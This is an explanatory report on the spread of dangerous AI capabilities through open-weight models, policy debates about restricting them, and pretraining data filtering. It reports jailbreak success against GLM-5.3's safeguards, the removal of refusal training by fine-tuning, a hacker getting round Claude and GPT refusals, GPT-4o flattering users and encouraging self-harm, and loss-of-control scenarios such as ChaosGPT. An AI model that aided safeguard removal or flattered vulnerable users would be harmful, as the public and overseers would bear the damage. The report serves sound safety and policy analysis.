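# Safeguards and Monitoring for Widely Distributed AI When Prevention Fails

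## How do dangerous AI capabilities spread beyond control?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, copy and change the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. People use these closed-weight models through a website or a programming interface. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, and the strongest now come from Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models).

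Publishing a model's weights has benefits. An organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to its own work, and build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or withdraw it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Publication can also help outside researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier (the most capable models of its time).

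An AI model has dangerous capabilities if it could do serious harm in the wrong hands, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with such weapons. Prevention means keeping these capabilities away from people who would misuse them. It has failed once unknown people have a capable model's weights and nobody can recall them, even if no one has yet done any harm or made a mistake. A planned release produces this condition, as theft would.

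Some observers think it is already too late to contain AI's hacking capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict AI's offensive hacking ability to benign users, and agreed.

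### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard inside the weights is either something the model has learned or something its developer deliberately kept it from learning. The most common is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards are outside the weights, in the service people use to access the model. An input filter checks each request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The company can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse, ban customers, and verify their identities.

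Filters work on a closed-weight model because every request has to pass through the developer's service. A downloaded model runs on a machine the user owns or rents, where the user decides which programs run. The filter is a separate program and the model works the same without it, so a user can leave it off without knowing any machine learning. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable, but still consider them valuable to release alongside open weights, presumably for the many users who want them.

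Refusal training takes more effort to remove, though often not much. People usually remove it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Businesses routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, safeguards inside open weights can at most make tampering harder. Thousands of text models whose safeguards have been removed by fine-tuning are already in circulation.

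Several recent open-weight models do little to resist misuse. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the comparison, so the contrast with Claude deserves some caution. Other testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests.

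### What a developer loses on release

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, cut off anyone's access, or fix the copies already in circulation.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The change reached every user because they were all using OpenAI's copy. OpenAI also makes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. If someone found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to download it, and anyone who preferred the faulty version could keep it indefinitely.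 Removing the model from Hugging Face would make it harder to find but wouldn't affect existing copies.

Users also modify open-weight models and share the results, often across several countries. Casper and colleagues note that this means any participant could introduce harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor, and makes it harder to establish who was responsible. This sharing also leaves researchers unsure of basic facts, such as how many people use a given model and for what.

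### Routes of spread

Deliberate release is the most visible route. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, offering it only through its own service and promising the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot had all the powers over its users that the developer of a closed-weight model has, but it lost them over anyone who then downloaded a copy.

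A dangerous capability can spread even when the company that first develops it restricts access, because other developers can release models with similar abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated, end-to-end exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later Fasano and colleagues reported the same kind of ability in GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders a head start of only months.

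A closed-weight model can spread without its developer's consent if someone steals its weights. The weights are files on a company's machines, and anyone who copied them would have the whole model without the filters and account checks around it. Unlike a public release, a theft might go unnoticed because the thief has good reason to hide it, so the developer might not realize that it had lost control of the model.

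A capability can also spread without the model's weights leaving the company. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, but has none of the filters or monitoring around it. How much Chinese open-weight models owe to distillation is in dispute. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recounts the accusations made in autumn 2026 by three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI), Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot replied that the gains of its earlier model, Kimi K3, came from original work on the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after the American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and argues that this counters the charge that Chinese models depend on it. That conclusion seems hasty, since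 Moonshot could have trained on answers that it or others had collected earlier. But the companies making the accusation are also Moonshot's competitors, and good architecture and distillation could both have contributed.

Even if nobody released, stole or distilled a frontier model, any given level of capability would keep getting cheaper to reach, because developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models that run on cheaper machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Once a capability needs only hardware that people keep at home, many more people can use it without being observed.

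Some larger open-weight models also cost less to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus. AISI compared the cost of a long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices. A run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. Processing the same amount of text cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack, so this comparison somewhat overstates its price advantage. On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's newer simulated networks at about $42.

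### How far open-weight models lag behind

Defenders can prepare between the time a capability first appears at the frontier and the time it becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of its length. Most measurements of this lag compare the date an open-weight model reached a given score with the earlier date when closed-weight models reached it.

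Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI researchers had earlier used Epoch AI's general index. AISI used its own hacking tests.

| Measured by | Period or date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
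|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | Leading models of the time | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 177 days |

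AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed-weight models released four months before it. AISI also ran models through a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stops partway may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

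The figures in the table disagree partly because they measure different abilities. A model can be close to the frontier in general and well behind it in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure. In a joint British and American test that same July, it scored 32.2% on hacking, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Raschka's three months is therefore a poor guide to how soon any particular dangerous ability will appear in a downloadable model.

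The date from which the lag is counted matters almost as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. AISI counts from release date to release date, whereas Barry's six to seven months appears to count back from October. GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month by then, since the US government's testing centre had published an assessment of it by 17 September. AISI's method would shorten Barry's figure by a month or more and bring it inside AISI's range, so the two hacking estimates conflict less than they seem to.

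The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores carry statistical error, and Epoch AI's researchers treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. By that standard, open-weight models took an average of four months to catch up. When the researchers required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

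The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI's researchers noticed the same tendency and suggest that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public tests. If so, public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter, since a company may have reached a given score months before it let anyone outside test the model. However, AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than its scores indicate.

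The trends also differ. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's average lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four in early 2026.

In July, AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, it had evidence that one open-weight model had done so. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's model performed about as well as Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights were published in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June, and AISI concludes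 that the lag between closed-weight and open-weight models has broadly held.

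## Is it better to prepare for the spread or to try to stop it?

If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability some months after closed-weight ones, governments can use those months in two ways. They can try to prolong the gap by controlling who gets advanced chips, model weights and access to the strongest models. Or they can assume the ability will spread anyway and spend the time making power grids, hospitals and laboratories harder to attack. Policy writers call the first approach nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, and the second adaptation or resilience. A government can do some of both, but strict nonproliferation limits what people may publish and own, so it needs a stronger justification than adaptation does.

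### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an unusually complete case for restriction. They would let a technology spread if it mainly helps defenders, but limit it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can help with bioweapons or attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group.

In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues reason that an engineered virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a vaccine. In infrastructure, they point out that power and water systems often run old software. Operators may be unable to stop the system to update it, or the software's maker may have closed, so a known flaw can go unfixed for years. An attacker needs only one such flaw. They also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people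 and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage.

Their nonproliferation plan has three parts:

- Compute security means tracking advanced AI chips as states track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where their owners had declared them.
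- Information security means keeping weights and research secrets away from terrorists and disloyal employees.
- AI security is their name for safeguards such as refusal training, filters and know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is), backed by government testing and legal liability.

The plan does not try to keep American weights from China. Hendrycks and colleagues think that stopping a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American AI companies depend on. They think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction is potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists would get the weights too. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

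The plan depends heavily on that ban, since filters and customer checks stop working once users run the model themselves. The ban depends on China's cooperation, because at least seven Chinese developers release highly capable systems with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to join out of self-interest, just as the United States and Russia cooperated on securing nuclear and chemical material after the Soviet collapse.

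So far China has encouraged open release. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and notes that open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. China has since introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* judged in October that they would not end open-weight releases. A ban on releasing the weights of models with virologist-level ability might still be possible, because it would cover one narrow ability and leave most releases alone, but nothing like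 it is in force.

### Why control gets harder with time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner answers Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make mass attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, society is not ready, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger.

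Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whichever models are the most capable at the time. Training these takes more computing power every year, so few organisations can do it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. That ability remains just as dangerous once it is no longer at the frontier, so a policy against misuse has to keep controlling it long afterwards.

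Training an AI model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. By 2022 a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for about 90% less. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government trying to restrict access to a particular AI ability would start by supervising a few large companies, but would soon have to supervise dozens of smaller ones and eventually people with gaming computers.

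Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become more invasive and less effective each year. She makes a similar point about chip export controls, which might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips but cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement.

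Toner proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer instead, while the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do. Companies can make the buffer last longer by keeping new models private for a while, so that comparable open-weight models come out later. Forecasting can make it start earlier, because defenders who know that an ability is coming can begin preparing before any model has it. One forecasting method is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks involved in making bioweapons. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

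Toner therefore favours some restriction, provided it is temporary. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. The two sides thus disagree less than their labels suggest. Almost everyone sees some value in delay, but they differ over how much force a government should use to extend it and what happens when it ends.

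### What preparation involves

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who can use it, from adaptation, which takes the spread of AI as given and reduces the resulting harm. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements to prosecute hackers across borders. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, such as by using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedy limits the damage through backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans to restart the grid. These measures help whether the attacker downloaded a model, stole one or used no AI at all.

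Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), add an argument based on liberty. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard chip export controls as a modest intervention and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they argue that a government serious about keeping AI capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. It would probably need to license releases, and might go on to control what researchers can publish.

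They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. A lasting ban could have badly damaged the security it was meant to protect. The comparison is limited because encryption is mainly defensive, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict only technology that favours attackers.

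Kapoor and Narayanan also offer evidence that defenders can cope with powerful offensive tools. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws, have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had deeper access to their own systems and could repair what they found. But fuzzers only find flaws, while recent AI models can also exploit them and work their way through a simulated corporate network, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition that would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

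They argue that information is only one obstacle to making bioweapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act on these now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could order equipment or tighten screening within months, but a new vaccine could easily take longer than any of the measured lags between closed and open models. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in biology, where the worst outcome is severe and some defences are slow to build.

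### What openness is worth

Any restriction on open weights also puts some of their benefits at risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these benefits and adds a caveat to most of them.

Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and a downloaded copy lets them repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model. But some research also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. Open weights also spread power, because people who have them can decide for themselves what the model may do instead of leaving that choice to the developer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing concentration of power as the clearest argument for openness, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*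 (2026). Openness does less to spread power among suppliers of chips and computing, a market that Kapoor and colleagues expect to remain highly concentrated.

Defenders can use open weights too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, The Next Web reports, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. Both could be right, since most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has to deploy a model during an attack.

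To weigh such benefits against the dangers, one needs to know how much danger a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk: the increase beyond what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already allow. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
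3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found that six had not completed it. Those six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

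Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two cases. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models have since become far better at hacking, so this second finding may no longer hold, but the test is still useful.

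The test also requires a realistic view of how much misuse closed models prevent. Uren describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around all of them. If closed models allow this much misuse, an open model of equal ability adds less risk than one might assume. But the developer of a closed model can close the hacker's account or strengthen the model's safeguards afterwards.

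Assessing marginal risk has a further weakness when developers release one model after another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. Suppose each release raises the risk of some attack by 2% over its current level, and a regulator approves any increase below 5%. Every release passes because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, but after twenty releases the risk is almost 50% higher than at the start. One remedy is to also compare every release with the risk at a fixed earlier date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

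Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for two organisations, the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai. Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that allow open release, yet the framework calls for stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones. It also makes the threshold depend on how well society could withstand the harm, so a release that would otherwise be too dangerous can become acceptable if society is prepared. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes several tiers of openness, based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. Tse and colleagues' approach is sensible but hard to apply, because weights published in one country soon reach all the others, and a developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

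### Whether there is enough time

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Defences may be too hard to put in place, or several new threats may arrive together, perhaps during an economic or political crisis. If AI advances that fast, she thinks society's chances are poor.

The buffer can also shrink without a new release if someone finds a way to get more out of a model people already have. A commenter on the forum post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply train it to reason at length before answering, using only about a thousand examples. Nobody could do this when the model came out. Tests before release can therefore underestimate what a downloaded model will eventually do.

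On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned that they expected advanced AI to fundamentally change both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GLM-5.2 had drawn wide attention the weekend before, while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

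Uren argued that open models had made this debate pointless. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This went somewhat beyond the evidence in June, when the best open-weight models were still months behind at hacking. His main prediction about hacking largely came true in the autumn, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Few people could run such a large model at home, though. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and Tse and colleagues note that running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But they also point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with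 everyone else.

Five months is enough time for a well-staffed software company to fix many flaws, but it is much less useful to a hospital that cannot easily replace its equipment. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model, is one attempt to use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such company programmes insufficient on their own. Bernardi and colleagues observe that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them.

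Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected preparation because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government handles badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is also a problem for their own position, because preparation will protect nobody if governments cannot carry it out, even if it is better than restriction in theory. In that case, a brief delay may be worth having despite some drawbacks, though it would help little if officials did not use the time.

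### AI that nobody controls

The argument for preparation has so far concerned people who misuse AI. Toner explicitly leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

Bernardi and colleagues do apply adaptation to one form of it, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest limiting automation in the most consequential roles, requiring human approval, and removing AI decision-makers that cause harm. Such rules could restrain institutions that obey the law, but they would do little about someone who deliberately runs a dangerous system without any controls, the case that concerns Hendrycks and colleagues. At least one person has been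 willing to try this. In 2023 an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, though it achieved nothing.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, which dates from early 2025, argues that safety researchers have neglected this risk. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs the system wants to keep control of it, and anyone running a downloaded model is free not to. According to the post, many researchers expected the danger to appear first inside the leading companies, which would give the world time to stop further open releases. The post gives four reasons for doubt:

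- A company might not disclose what it had seen.
- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning.
- Other companies might keep releasing open models anyway.
- Governments have not committed themselves to stopping them.

The post offers no solution and argues that an effective ban would have to be global and would probably require extreme surveillance. Toner objects to strict nonproliferation on similar grounds. The risk of losing control of AI therefore gives governments a stronger reason to restrict open models, but it doesn't make the restrictions any easier to enforce.

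In the comments, an AI control researcher replied that controlled models could defend against uncontrolled ones, especially if the more powerful developers kept theirs under control. Another commenter noted that anyone who downloads free weights still needs chips to run them. A rogue system might therefore face many more controlled copies, running on far more computing power. These are good reasons to think that one uncontrolled model would not necessarily win. They are weaker if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about attackers' advantages, because an AI that helped release a dangerous virus could do serious harm without outcompeting the others.

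Unlike the forum post, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. They would still suspend the release of any model that crossed their existing red lines for loss of control. Concordia AI also drew attention to the danger in May, when its newsletter reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating across frontier models while safeguards against misuse were improving.

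Even so, the omission fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Tse and colleagues accept that users can remove an open model's safeguards, that nobody can monitor every copy, and that a flaw in a popular model can spread to everything built on it, with no way to force a fix. All three problems would matter if a model began to act against its users' wishes. No catastrophe of this kind is publicly known, with open or closed models, so they may be right that direct evidence is lacking. But the clearest evidence would be an incident involving an open model, and by then its developer could not recall the model.

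## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model before release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can decide what the model learns. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in the weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can access it. Data filtering instead removes hazardous documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain.

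O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models they trained from scratch. Most of the team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and AISI. They published their methods in much more detail than AI companies usually do, so their filter is a good example of how filtering works.

### Building a filter

A developer first has to define the hazard. As a stand-in for actual weapons instructions, O'Brien and colleagues chose biology that relates to biological weapons but is harmless in itself. They took their definition from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of such knowledge, whose makers had also gathered 24,453 related scientific papers. A company filtering for real hazards would have to decide for itself what counts as hazardous, which is harder because the same finding about how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

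The next screen takes little computing power. The researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from the papers, and kept 6,178 that were characteristic of those papers. A program then searched every document for these terms. Nearly 92% of the about 410 million documents in the main training set passed and needed no further review.

The other 8% contained at least two of the terms, but a harmless page about flu vaccines might too. To sort these documents, O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier, a small AI model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document by how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer removes everything above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

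The developer then trains the model on the remaining data and tests whether the dangerous knowledge is missing and the other abilities are intact. The fairest comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may have to start again.

Filtering out hazardous documents is difficult even with an accurate filter. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents and 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, so 10,000 are hazardous in total. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the rest would leave 100 hazardous documents in the training data and discard about 5 million harmless ones. Only about 1 in 500 of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

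A second filter could recheck everything the first one removed. If it restored 90% of the harmless documents, the loss would fall to about 500,000. But if it also restored 1% of the hazardous ones, the number in the training data would almost double, to 199. How much that matters depends on what those documents contain and how much a model can learn from each. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models, which tend to learn more from fewer examples, will need stricter filters.

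### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion came from a separate set of documents with a higher share of scientific text.

In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main set and 9.36% of the final set. In another version, they used the classifier on the final set only, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. Much of what the word search flagged was probably harmless. When they used the classifier on both sets and removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, they lost just 0.94% of the main set.

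The table compares three of the filtered models with the unfiltered one. Each hazard question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. For the "options hidden" column, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four answers together.

| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
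|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, plus classifier on the final set | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but still scored around 35% when the options were shown. Some of that score may reflect test technique rather than knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP test. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

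Filtering did little or no harm to the models' scores on the general tests, which cover knowledge, common sense and reading. Two of the filtered models had higher averages, but mostly because of a single reading test, so this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Even the most compute-intensive version, in which the classifier checked both sets of documents, added only 0.83% to the computing used for training, including the work of building the filter.

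The most important result for open weights is that the filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning by a simulated attacker. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, and the resistance lasted through all 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as more than ten times better than earlier methods.

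The likely reason is that fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a safeguard has only suppressed, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards added after pretraining soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

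### Results from other developers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered for a broader hazard, removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter eliminated a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter eliminated 42% of the advantage with the options shown and all of it with the options hidden. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

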